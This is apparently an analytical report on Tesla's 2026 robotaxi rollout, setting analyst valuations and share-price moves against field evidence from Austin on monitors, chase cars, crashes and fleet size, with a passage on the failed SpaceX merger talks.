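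In *Autonomous Vehicles*, ARK Invest's head of investment analysis, Tasha Keeney, says that Tesla's robotaxis already have a 35% cost advantage over Waymo's because Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers and then adds its sensors. She expects the advantage to reach as much as 50% per mile at scale. Her $0.25 fare depends on these lower costs. She compares it with about $2.80 a mile for a ride with a human driver and a little under $1 for driving one's own car.

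Such fares could attract people who now drive themselves. Ride-hailing accounts for only about 1% of urban miles in the United States, and Keeney estimates that 140,000 robotaxis could replace all of it. Tesla builds about that many cars in a month. Replacing all urban driving would take 24 million robotaxis.

Keeney also points to the video Tesla collects from millions of customers' cars, while its rivals have only thousands of vehicles. This is an advantage in training software, but Waymo was already running a much larger driverless service with far fewer cars, so the amount of data can't be decisive by itself.

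ARK Invest's *Tesla Discloses Robotaxi Roadmap For 2026, & More* (2026) puts the enterprise value of all robotaxi platforms, including Tesla's competitors, at about $34 trillion by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with a fare of $0.25 a mile. At that fare, 24 million robotaxis each driving 200 paid miles a day would cover 1.75 trillion miles a year and take in about $438 billion. ARK's $34 trillion is 78 times that annual revenue, before costs are deducted.

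Higher fares and revenue from other countries would narrow the gap. Keeney sees healthy demand at $0.75 to $1.50 a mile, and her estimate is not limited to the United States. At $1 a mile, the same American fleet would take in $1.75 trillion, and the ratio would fall to 19. But Tesla would still have to build 24 million robotaxis by 2030, 800 times the 30,000 that Morgan Stanley expected it to have that year.

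Morgan Stanley estimated in March that Tesla's robotaxis could cost about $0.81 a mile to run, so Tesla would have to cut its costs by more than two-thirds just to break even at the lowest fare of $0.25. Outsiders had little information to check such estimates against. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in January that its revenue and cost per mile were "not meaningful to discuss at the moment", Fortune reported.

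Keeney says the biggest risk to her forecast is that other carmakers are reluctant to promise large fleets. This threatens the industry's total more than it threatens Tesla, which builds its own cars and could gain customers if its rivals ran short of cars.

Tesla was also the largest holding in ARK's main fund, at about 10%. That doesn't make ARK's reasoning wrong, but it gave the firm a financial interest in persuading other investors.

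### Wedbush and the highest target

Dan Ives of Wedbush had a price target of $600, the highest on Wall Street and 34% above the closing price on 22 January. He set out his reasons in December, before the first rides without monitors. Molla reports in *Dan Ives’ rosy predictions for Tesla* that Ives expected Tesla to offer robotaxis in more than 30 cities during 2026 and to win about 70% of the global market for autonomous driving over the next decade.

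Ives thought the share of Tesla customers with FSD could rise from 12% to above 50%. Supplying the software to one more car costs little, so the increase would raise profits much faster than revenue. He also expected the Trump administration to weaken states' control over self-driving cars, which would remove one obstacle to expanding to the 30 cities.

On these assumptions, he thought Tesla could be worth $2 trillion within a year and, in his bull case, $3 trillion by the end of 2026, or about $800 a share. Teslarati quoted him as predicting a "monster year" as Tesla's "autonomous and robotics chapter begins".

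The 70% market share is the boldest part of the forecast. Waymo and several Chinese companies already had driverless services, while Tesla had almost none. Customers can also switch between taxi apps more easily than between cars, which makes such a large share harder to keep. The Austin rides supported Ives's view that Tesla could run a taxi without an employee inside, but they were not evidence about market share.

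### The case for selling

On 5 January, Joseph Spak of UBS advised clients to sell Tesla, with a price target of $247, though he did not doubt the technology. According to Ahmed (2026), in *UBS Sticks With Sell on Tesla (TSLA) as AI Optimism Runs Ahead*, he listed "taking out the safety driver in Austin robotaxi" first among events that could lift the shares in 2026. Spak thought such milestones could make 2026 a good year for the stock.

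Spak still advised selling because he thought many of these developments were "already (more than) baked into the stock price". Analysts' forecasts of Tesla's profit for 2025 and 2026 had fallen by about half in a year, yet the shares had kept rising. Investors must have been assigning more value to robotaxis and robots as the car business lost value. The rise on 22 January fits Spak's list of catalysts and doesn't refute his rating, which concerns what the shares are worth.

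GLJ Research, which also advised selling the stock, objected to Tesla's plan to stop selling FSD in the United States for a single payment of $8,000 and offer it only by subscription from 14 February. Tesla's supporters had long described the software as an asset that would gain value as it improved. GLJ thought the change ended that argument, since a subscriber owns nothing that can appreciate.

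Ryan Brinkman of JPMorgan made the harshest case in April, valuing the shares at $145, 60% below their price. According to *A J.P. Morgan analyst sees 60% downside to Tesla stock* (Tully, 2026), analysts in June 2022 had expected Tesla to deliver 1.366 million cars in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla delivered 358,000, yet its share price had risen 50% since those forecasts, as investors hoped for profits further in the future.

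Brinkman warned them to consider the time value of money. If robotaxis are worth $125 a share, as Morgan Stanley estimated, a two-year delay in all their profits would reduce that value to $103 at a discount rate of 10%. The loss of $22 would be larger than the $17.91 that the shares gained on 22 January.

He also doubted that Tesla would earn a good return on its new investments. It planned to spend $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up from $8.5 billion in 2025. Tesla had few serious rivals when it entered the electric-car market, but it was following Waymo in robotaxis and faced many American and Chinese manufacturers in robots.

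Tully thought even $145 a share might be too high. That price would value Tesla at about $544 billion, or 84 times the $6.5 billion in profit that Brinkman expected for 2026. The calculation includes little value for businesses that had yet to earn a profit, and Tesla's supporters and critics disagree about how much those businesses are worth.

### What analysts changed after the Austin rides

Barclays raised its price target from $350 to $360 after the rides began, Barchart reported. The increase was smaller than the stock's gain on the day, and the new target was still 20% below the market price.

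A week later, the investment research firm Morningstar made a larger change, raising its estimate of Tesla's fair value from $300 to $400. Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* cites robotaxis, FSD and Optimus as reasons for the increase. The firm saw the removal of employees from the cars as a sign that the software was progressing well. But Tesla had by then also announced plans to expand to seven more cities and mass-produce Optimus, so removing the employees can account for only part of the increase.

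| Firm | Advice or view | Value per share | Compared with $449.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush | Buy | $600 | +34% |
| Morgan Stanley | Neutral | $425 | −5% |
| Morningstar | Fairly valued | $400 | −11% |
| Barclays | Neutral | $360 | −20% |
| UBS | Sell | $247 | −45% |

Of the 41 analysts Barchart counted, 15 recommended buying Tesla, 17 holding and nine selling. Their average target was $400.94, about 11% below the close on 22 January. A typical analyst already thought the shares too expensive before the news pushed the price higher.

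### What Musk promised for Optimus

In his post about the Austin rides, Musk wrote, "Solving real-world AI for Optimus will be 100X harder than cars." Investors could read this as a warning not to expect a quick move from taxis to robots.

He had sounded more confident in Davos earlier that day. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought Tesla would be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. By then, he said, a customer could "basically ask it to do anything you'd like". He said Tesla would sell the robots only once they were very reliable and safe and had a very wide range of functions. Engadget's *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* pointed out that these conditions gave him an excuse if the robots were late.

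A year earlier, Musk had made a "very rough guess" that Tesla would deliver robots to other companies in the second half of 2026, The Irish Times reported. In the week of the Davos speech, he warned that early production of Optimus and the Cybercab would be "agonizingly slow".

Musk told the Davos audience that some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factory. Six days later he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", Electrek reported. He said the robots were there mainly to learn, and he did not expect significant production until about the end of 2026.

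Morgan Stanley valued Optimus at $60 a share, or about $225 billion, more than it allotted to Tesla's cars. The bank expected humanoid robots to become a market worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century. It then halved its estimate of Optimus's value because the project was at such an early stage. ARK Invest put the potential market at about $26 trillion, split almost evenly between industrial and household work.

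UBS expected much slower progress. In April, when it no longer advised selling Tesla, it forecast 5,000 Optimus robots in 2027 and 30,000 by 2030, according to the Miami Herald's *UBS resets Tesla stock price for the rest of 2026*. Even at a hypothetical $50,000 each, 30,000 robots would bring in only $1.5 billion. Morgan Stanley's valuation of Optimus, like its valuation of robotaxis, depends mainly on what happens after 2030.

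### Does success in driving make the robot more likely?

Self-driving cars and humanoid robots both have to turn camera images into movements, in places their designers can't fully predict. Tesla trains a neural network to do this for its cars, and Ashok Elluswamy has said the company is adapting the same model for Optimus. If the network can drive customers around Austin without a person to correct it, investors have some reason to trust the method for other machines.

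Morgan Stanley listed Tesla's training data, in-house chips, mass-production experience and energy business as advantages in robotics. A profitable taxi service could also help pay for the robots.

The hardware is a serious objection. Tesla already knew how to build a reliable car when it began to automate driving, and the software only has to steer, accelerate and brake. A humanoid robot must keep its balance and coordinate many joints. It may also fall on someone if it loses power while walking, whereas a car in trouble can usually stop.

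Robots differ from cars even more because they have to use hands. A robot has to grip objects that may be soft, slippery or fragile, whereas a car is meant to avoid contact. Gripping requires control of force as well as position, and driving experience is little help in learning to control force.

Tesla also lacked comparable data for Optimus, because it had no similar fleet of robots in homes and factories. By January its customers had driven about 7.4 billion miles with FSD, and they had paid for the cars that recorded the data. Tesla could generate robot data from simulations or from people demonstrating tasks, but it had to pay for this itself.

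Robotaxis and Optimus also have different customers. Millions of people already pay for taxi rides, so Tesla can estimate demand and compare its costs with Uber's. A household robot has no established price, and its owner may expect it to cook, clean and care for a relative. Factories can start by using Optimus for fewer tasks, but they can also buy cheaper machines built for a single job.

These objections weaken the link between cars and robots without removing it. Suppose an investor gives Optimus a 30% chance of success if Tesla's general approach to AI works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The Austin rides raise the investor's confidence in that approach from 60% to 65%. The chance that Optimus succeeds then rises from 22% to 23%:

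- **Before:** 60% × 30% + 40% × 10% = 22%
- **After:** 65% × 30% + 35% × 10% = 23%

Morgan Stanley valued Optimus at $120 a share before halving that estimate. If success is worth $120 a share, a one-percentage-point increase in its probability adds $1.20, or about 7% of the day's $17.91 gain. Optimus could have contributed more only if investors thought it was far more valuable than Morgan Stanley did, or more closely tied to driving.

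The timing also suggests that Musk's remarks on Optimus in Davos had a limited effect. The Irish Times, in its report of the speech, said Tesla's shares were up 1.7% in late morning trading in New York. Musk had not yet posted about the Austin rides, and the gain also reflected the tariff relief and his comments on self-driving. The shares rose about another 2.4% from that level by the close.

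## What riders and observers found, January to March 2026

Most of the value that analysts gave Tesla's robotaxis depended on what would happen in the 2030s. But people in Austin could watch the road or order a ride to check whether some cars were running without a safety monitor.

### The cars behind the robotaxis

On the day of the announcement, Joe Tegtmeyer posted a video on X of two Robotaxis in Austin, each with a black Tesla close behind. Electrek argued that Tesla had only moved the monitor to another car, and that nobody would need to follow a robotaxi whose software was ready to drive alone. It added that Tesla could not expand a service that needed two cars for every ride.

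Electrek accepted that the chase cars were a temporary measure for testing. On this milder reading, they were a step between a monitor in the front seat and no staff nearby. Someone in a chase car had a poorer view of the road ahead than a monitor on board and, as one Electrek reader pointed out, might have to drive one car while supervising another. Relying on chase cars therefore meant that Tesla trusted its software more than before, though not completely.

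The Drive gave one reason for that trust. Earlier versions of FSD handed control to the driver after certain errors, but a recent version kept trying to recover on its own. Alex Roy, who had just crossed the country from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla without taking over, saw this happen twice, and the car recovered both times. A robotaxi needs this ability when nobody is in the front seats to take control. The Drive still expected the chase cars to stay.

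Musk told investors on 28 January that "as of maybe yesterday or so" Tesla no longer used a chase car, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Ashok Elluswamy also said the service was running without a "rear car". By their account, chase cars had followed paying customers for about five days at most, and Tesla had suspended the service for two of those days. That was a short test, although Tesla had been running empty cars in Austin since December.

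Musk and Elluswamy had not mentioned the chase cars when announcing the rides. Shareholders had submitted a question about the cars for the call, but Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it as "already covered". By then the two men had said only that the cars were gone. They had not said whether the staff in the cars could stop a robotaxi, how often the staff had needed to, or why Tesla had withdrawn the cars.

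In a filing to California's utilities regulator on 13 February, Tesla said it also employed remote operators in Austin and the Bay Area, according to DSHR's Blog's *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026). A driverless service can use remote help, as Waymo's does, but Waymo's staff advise the car without driving it, while Tesla's can take over the controls.

### Forty-two rides with a monitor

David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast who had driven 10,000 miles on FSD without intervening, travelled to Austin to find an unsupervised Robotaxi. All 42 of his rides had a monitor, who sat in the driver's seat on the last five. Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* reported on 28 January that no rider was known to have had an unsupervised ride since the announcement, and called it "another marketing stunt".

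Moss's 42 rides are weaker evidence than they sound. Ethan McKenna of Robotaxi Tracker had estimated that two or three of about 50 cars were unsupervised. If one car in twenty had no monitor and Tesla's app assigned cars at random, the chance of 42 monitored rides in a row would be:

**0.95⁴² ≈ 12%**

Moss would have been unlucky, but not remarkably so. A winter storm also made his search harder. It hit Austin on 24 January, two days after the announcement, and Tesla may have kept its unsupervised cars off the road for longer than the rest of its fleet. Elluswamy said on the investor call that some customers had taken unsupervised rides the previous week and that the service was continuing.

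Electrek found the timing suspicious because the storm made the claim harder to check and Tesla's results were due on 28 January. Tesla knew the results date but had no control over the storm. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* later reported 170 consecutive logged rides without a monitor, so the charge that the rides were a one-time show did not hold up.

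### The results of 28 January

On the call, Musk said the amount of autonomy would "increase dramatically, I think, every month". He expected fully autonomous Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year, if regulators approved. In his opening remarks and his answers to shareholders, he gave no date for removing the remaining monitors in Austin. He said Tesla was being "paranoid about safety" and wanted to check for unusual problems in each city, such as a Los Angeles intersection with about 20 traffic lights.

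Musk also said the number of robotaxis would probably "double every month". At that rate, the 500 he claimed would have grown to 2,000 by the end of March and about a million by the end of December. Most of the 500 still had an employee in the front, so the forecast was not about unsupervised cars.

Tesla's budget of more than $20 billion for 2026 would pay for six factories, including ones for the Cybercab and Optimus, and for computers to train AI. It did not cover the solar-cell and chip factories that Musk also wanted. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said the company had more than $44 billion in cash and investments and had talked to banks about borrowing against future robotaxi income.

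Tesla's operations brought in $14.7 billion of cash in 2025, according to the quarterly figures in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). If they brought in the same amount in 2026, Tesla's planned investment of $20 billion would leave a shortfall of $5.3 billion. Tesla invested only $2.5 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to invest an average of more than $5.8 billion in each remaining quarter to meet the plan.

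RTHK's *Tesla profits tumble on lower EV sales, AI spending* (2026) reported that Tesla would also stop making its luxury cars, the Model S and Model X, and convert their part of the factory in Fremont, California, to build Optimus robots. Musk's long-term goal for that space was a million robots a year. He planned to show a new version of Optimus within a few months but warned that production would grow more slowly than for a new car, because none of the robot's parts had an existing supply chain.

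Tesla's shares initially rose in after-hours trading, which Morningstar attributed to the plans for robotaxis and robots. They fell soon after the market opened on Thursday, according to Sparks's *Tesla Stock Dips as Investors Weigh Its Fourth-Quarter Results* (2026). Barchart's *Should You Buy the Post-Earnings Selloff in Tesla Stock?* (2026) blamed the spending forecast and Tesla's first annual fall in revenue.

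The two responses are compatible, because an investor can welcome a robotaxi business and still pay less for the shares after learning that the business will cost more to build. But Tesla also announced an investment in xAI, Musk's AI company, on the same day, so it's hard to say exactly how much each piece of news contributed to the price change.

### Counting unsupervised cars

In February, Jefferies analysts spent two days in Austin and took 15 rides with Tesla and 19 through Uber, 14 of those in Waymo cars, according to Stocktwits. Only two of the Tesla rides had no monitor. Tesla charged about 60% less than UberX, Uber's standard service, but its cars took longer to arrive, chose poor routes and had trouble picking up and dropping off passengers. More than a quarter of the time, the analysts could not get a Tesla, PWS reported.

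Two of the analysts' 15 rides, or 13%, were unsupervised. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 40%. If the share was still 5%, as McKenna's January estimate implied, the analysts had about a 17% chance of getting two or more unsupervised rides. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the share had grown, though it makes it very unlikely that most rides were unsupervised.

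Jefferies chose areas where both Tesla and Waymo operated, so its rides were not a random sample. The same car could have provided both unsupervised rides.

Molla's *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin* reports that by early March, McKenna's Robotaxi Tracker had identified eight unsupervised cars in Austin, but only one had been seen in the previous week. The other seven were last seen about three weeks earlier. Molla concluded that the number on the road was roughly unchanged since January and might have fallen.

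The tracker relies on sightings sent in by the public, so it can miss cars that are in service. In a question on the January call, a shareholder put Tesla's fleet at 200 vehicles "based on public tracking", and Musk answered that it was well over 500. If both figures covered the same cities, public tracking had missed more than half the cars.

The total of eight also includes any car that ever ran without a monitor, even if Tesla later put one back. The dates of the last sightings are more informative. Volunteers last reported seven cars at about the same time, but those dates should have been spread over several weeks if volunteers were missing cars at random. This suggests that Tesla had cut back, or that whoever had been reporting the cars had stopped.

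Jefferies and the tracker used different methods, and neither found the rapid increase Musk had described. The expansion Gary Black called imminent in January had not begun in Austin by early March.

### The crash record

Transport Topics reported nine crashes, while Claims Journal's version of the same story reported eight. Federal records for July to November 2025 support the count of nine.

Tesla files these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash if its automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact and the crash caused an injury or a certain amount of property damage. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists three reports for July, four for September and one each for October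 and November.

The ninth was a minor collision in which a person on a motor scooter touched the back of a Robotaxi waiting at a red light and rode off along the pavement, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Anyone counting before Tesla reported this collision would have found eight, which may explain the discrepancy.

By mid-February the total number of reported crashes was 14. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported that the five new crashes had happened in December and January. Three more reports, one for January and two for March, brought the total to 17.

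Until May, the public could see little more than these numbers, because Tesla had withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* printed the descriptions once Tesla released them. Alvarez sorts the crashes by cause:

| Cause | July–November 2025 | December 2025–March 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
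| Another road user hit the Tesla | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The Tesla hit something while driving itself | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| A remote operator hit something | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **8** | **17** |

Most of the crashes happened at low speed. While driving themselves, the cars hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole, two kerbs and a dog, which ran away. The most serious injury was to a safety monitor, who went to hospital in pain after an SUV hit the Robotaxi from behind.

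The two crashes involving remote operators matter most for a service without monitors. In both, the car had stopped and the monitor had asked for help. The operator then drove it into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Without a monitor, Tesla would need another way to learn that a car was stuck, and nobody on board could stop a remote operator from making the same mistake.

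Electrek estimated in February that Tesla had one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that this was nearly four times the rate for human drivers. The comparison is probably too harsh on Tesla, because at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passenger on board, and paid miles presumably leave out the distance that cars drive empty. Human drivers also rarely report minor crashes, such as scraping a kerb at 2 mph.

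Leaving out the crashes other people caused would make Tesla look better, but the comparison would be fair only if the figures for human drivers also excluded them. NHTSA does not adjust its counts for distance, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive.

All 17 cars had a safety monitor on board, so the software might have performed worse without one. Tesla had reported no crash of an unsupervised car by the end of March, but so few were running that this is weak evidence of their safety.

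### How long the gain lasted

Tesla's shares lost all of their 22 January gain within four trading days. According to Stoculator, they fell 3.1% to $435.20 on Monday 26 January, which erased about four-fifths of the gain. Sigmanomics (2026) gives a close of $431.24 on 28 January, before investors had seen the quarterly results. That is 21 cents below the price before the announcement. The difference is too small to establish the exact day the gain disappeared, but ConvexTrade's *Tesla (TSLA) in 2026* confirms that the shares ended January even lower, at $430.41.

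| Date | News | Close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Reports of chase cars | $449.06 | −0.1% |
| 26 January | First trading day after the storm began | $435.20 | −3.1% |
| 29 January | Response to quarterly results | $416.56 (probable) | −3.4% |
| 17 February | Reports of 14 crashes | $410.63 | −1.6% |
| 26 February | Jefferies' test (probable date) | $408.58 | −2.1% |

ConvexTrade lists January's lowest close as $416.56 but doesn't give the date; 29 January seems most likely. If so, the shares rose 3.3% the next day. The February prices come from StatMuse.

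None of the findings from Austin clearly moved the shares. The falls of 1.6% and 2.1% in February were smaller than Tesla's typical daily move of about 2.9%. The drop on 26 January came two days before Electrek reported Moss's failed search, although investors could have read his posts on X earlier. Larger falls came on days without any of these reports, including one of 3.8% on 4 February.

Tesla's shares never closed above their pre-announcement price in February or March. On 19 March they reached their lowest level since September 2025, according to Trading Economics, and on 30 March they closed at $355.28. The next day they rose 4.6%, a bigger gain than on the day of Musk's announcement, and ended the month at $371.75, by StockAlarm's figures. That was 17% below the close on 22 January.

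## Share prices and robotaxi news, April to December 2026

Tesla began building the Cybercab in April 2026 and expanded its unsupervised service to Dallas and Houston. In June, reports put the number of unsupervised cars in active use at only about 20. Waymo had by then passed 500,000 rides a week, according to *Tesla Falls 3% as Cybercab Launch Leaves Deployment Questions Unanswered* (Moadel, 2026). At 25 trips a day per car, about the same rate as Waymo's, Tesla's 20 cars would have provided 3,500 rides a week, less than 1% of Waymo's total.

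In early June, Tesla extended unsupervised rides across the Austin metropolitan area, according to RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*. Tesla could do this without adding cars, but customers would then wait longer because the same few cars would have farther to drive. On 20 August, seven months after Musk's first announcement, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors.

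By late July Tesla had added Miami, Orlando and Tampa. It told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Electrek had estimated one crash per 57,000 miles for the cars with monitors. At that rate 380,000 miles would have produced six or seven crashes, most of them minor, so Tesla's claim depends heavily on how it defines "notable". The shares nevertheless fell 14.5% on 23 July, after weak profits and the decision to keep the fleet small.

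The service then grew faster. Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It had driven about 620,000 of those miles in six weeks, or more than 14,000 a day.

### Las Vegas permits, 21 August

On Thursday 20 August, Nevada regulators approved robotaxi permits in Las Vegas for Tesla, Uber and Waymo. By Friday morning, Tesla was up 4% at $357.91 and Uber was up 2% at $79.79, according to *Tesla Rallies 4% on Europe Semi Launch and Las Vegas Robotaxi Permits* (Moadel, 2026). Alphabet, Waymo's owner, was up only 0.3%, and the S&P 500 was up 0.4%.

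Tesla and Uber shares had usually moved in opposite directions on robotaxi news, but this time both companies had received the same permit. Uber's gain is consistent with investors selling its shares when Tesla gets ahead, rather than whenever robotaxis make progress.

The permit is unlikely to explain all of Tesla's rise. A 4% gain added about $50 billion to the company's market value, which is a lot for permission to operate in one city alongside two competitors. Tesla had also announced a European launch event for its electric truck, the Semi, and Engadget had published Bonk's report on the Austin fleet the day before. On the negative side, Tesla was recalling 2.98 million cars in China because passengers might be unable to open the doors after a crash.

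### The Cybercab launch, 3 and 4 September

Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets on Thursday 3 September. Its shares rose 5% to close at $376.37. The Texas Tribune attributed the gain to hopes that the cars would catch on quickly. Robotaxi Tracker then counted more than 200 unsupervised Teslas in six cities, compared with more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 14.

The launch event that evening was by invitation only. Tesla didn't livestream it and gave few figures, Moadel reported. Tesla had registered only 45 Cybercabs in Texas by the day before the event. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which federal safety standards generally require, and Tesla had not applied for an exemption. Gary Black called the event largely a bust. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management was more hopeful and predicted that Tesla would add 300 Cybercabs in Austin within a month.

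The shares fell 3% to $363.80 on Friday morning and kept falling. A 4% gain to $366.84 the following Tuesday implies that they closed on Friday at about $353, roughly 6% below Thursday's close and also below their pre-launch price of about $358. The S&P 500 lost about 0.4% on Friday, according to the market ticker of the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., so the broader market explains little of the fall.

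Investors had done much the same in October 2024, when they bought Tesla shares before the Cybercab unveiling and sold them afterwards. Both times Tesla had publicised the event in advance, which gave investors time to build up their hopes. In January, Musk announced the rides without notice on a Thursday afternoon, and the shares kept their gain through the next trading day.

### Tesla and Uber on 8 September

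American markets were closed on Monday for Labor Day. By Tuesday afternoon Tesla had gained 4%, while Uber had fallen 4% to $73.10 and Lyft had also fallen. The S&P 500 was down about 0.4%. Moadel (2026), in *Uber Falls 4% on Tesla Cybercab Threat as Slovenia Clears Full Self-Driving*, attributed the divergence to the Cybercab, and Tesla's gain also to progress in Europe.

Slovenia had just become the sixth European country to approve FSD. It is a small market, and the approval covered only the version that needs an attentive driver, so it gave investors no reason to sell Uber. The Cybercab launch is a better explanation for Uber's fall, but it was already five days old, and investors had marked Tesla down for it on Friday. Part of Tesla's rise on Tuesday may have been a rebound from that loss.

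Uber's own business offered no obvious cause. Its second-quarter revenue had risen 12% from a year earlier, to $14.19 billion.

### Whether the same news had the same effect

| Trading day | News | Tesla | Uber | Lyft | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | First rides without monitors | +4.15% | more than −3% (during the day) | −1.6% | +0.55% |
| 21 August | Las Vegas permits | +4% (morning) | +2% (morning) | n/a | +0.4% (morning) |
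| 3 September | Cybercabs on the road in Austin | +5% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 4 September | Reaction to the launch event | about −6% | n/a | n/a | −0.4% |
| 8 September | Cybercab and Slovenia's approval | +4% (afternoon) | −4% (afternoon) | lower | −0.4% |

Tesla's shares still rose 4% or 5% when there was good robotaxi news. Assuming a beta of 2, Tesla's abnormal return was about 3.2% on the morning of 21 August and 4.7% on the afternoon of 8 September, compared with 3.1% on 22 January. Uber's shares still fell when investors thought Tesla had gained an advantage over Uber.

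Tesla's shares rose by about the same percentage in January, when it had two or three unsupervised cars, as in September, when it had more than 200. One would expect this if investors had already counted on much of the service's growth.

Tesla's shares also lost their 3 September gain after the Cybercab launch faster, in one trading day compared with about four for the January gain. The evidence covers only a few days, which journalists wrote about because the shares had moved. In January the shares moved more than 3.5% on about one trading day in three, so some of the matches between news and price are probably coincidence.

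### From 45 Cybercabs to more than 1,000

The September launch did not immediately put many more cars into service. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026), published on 22 September, reported that volunteers tracking the service had seen only eight active robotaxis in Austin over seven days. In late October Tesla enlarged its Houston service area, though it had just 34 cars to cover it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

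The same week, Musk declared victory over Waymo. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally. The eight Tesla cars counted in September could not have outdriven Waymo's Austin fleet, so either Tesla had put many more on the road within five weeks or the count had missed many of them.

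By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, almost 25 times as many as on the eve of the launch. It added 285 of them on a single day, 26 November. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that riders had logged only 518. Tesla maintains its own entries on the state's list of driverless cars, and a registered car may still be parked at the factory. But the riders' count leaves out any car that none of them has come across.

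On 2 December, Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's whole fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. By this count, Tesla passed Morgan Stanley's end-of-2026 forecast of 1,000 about a month early. It is less certain that 1,000 cars were carrying passengers. If the 1,300 include every registered Cybercab, about 200 are other cars, mostly Model Ys. Adding those to the 518 Cybercabs that riders had logged gives roughly 700.

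Either way, Morgan Stanley's forecast was much closer than Musk's. In January he had predicted monthly doubling, which implied about a million robotaxis by the end of December. He had also hoped to have driverless Teslas in up to half of the United States by then, but in early December the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis were in Texas and Florida, which have looser rules than most states.

The public can order rides through Tesla's app within its service areas, which in Austin now include the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Customers in Austin or Dallas may get a Cybercab, and Tesla planned to introduce the car in Miami on 10 December. Many people may not want a driverless ride. In a Pew survey in February, seven in ten American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car.

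Tesla also announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. It did not say whether this included miles with an employee on board. If all the miles were unsupervised, the cars had averaged about 100,000 miles a day since early September, seven times their pace over the summer. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

### Third-quarter results

Tesla's share price fell gradually while the Cybercab fleet multiplied. *Tesla Stock Price Prediction* (Jadeja, 2026) gives a price of $363.95 in late November, 3% below the close on launch day. By then investors were paying more attention to a possible merger between Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company.

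On 21 October, Tesla reported earnings of 48 cents a share, above analysts' forecast of 45 cents, and revenue of $28.05 billion, just below their forecast of $28.13 billion. FSD subscriptions later stood at 1.74 million, up from 1.04 million a year earlier.

The shares fell that evening, although the figures gave investors little reason to sell. MarketWatch's *Tesla's stock falls as Elon Musk leaves investors wanting more* (2026) described the merger as arguably the biggest thing on investors' minds, but Tesla's head of investor relations had opened the question session by ruling out questions about it.

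Musk told investors on the call that robotaxis would become "noticeable" in the second quarter of 2027 and "a big deal" in the third or fourth. Many of his earlier forecasts had also put major results about a year away.

### The merger talks with SpaceX

Musk confirmed in October that Tesla and SpaceX were considering a merger. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he called it a good idea but said shareholders would have to support it. *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explained that he had a strong motive, because he controls more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth at Tesla. Analysts expected SpaceX to have to pay Tesla's shareholders 20% to 30% more than the market price.

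On 27 October Tesla closed 4% higher at $407. Phillips (2026), in *Tesla Closed Up 4% at $407*, reported that Wall Street put the chance of a merger at 52%. Musk claimed victory over Waymo in the same few days, so a reader who looked only for robotaxi news could easily have attributed the gain to that claim.

The shares rose again in early December, gaining 13% in roughly a week, from $363.95 in late November to about $411 on Friday 4 December, while the S&P 500 hardly moved. On Wednesday 2 December, Tesla announced its 10 million miles and the Miami launch. On Thursday its chair, Robyn Denholm, told the annual meeting that she was leading the merger negotiations, and on Friday China partly approved more of Tesla's driver-assistance features.

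Tesla and SpaceX announced on 7 December that they had ended their merger talks because they couldn't agree on a price. Tesla's shares fell 10.36% to $368.12, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Nvidia, Tesla sell-off deepens* (2026). This returned them to within about 1% of their late-November price, even though the robotaxis and the Chinese approval were unaffected, so most of the rise had probably come from hopes of a merger.

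A rough calculation supports this. Suppose investors gave the merger a 52% chance and expected a premium of 20% over what Tesla was worth on its own:

**share price = value without a merger × (1 + 52% × 20%) = value without a merger × 1.104**

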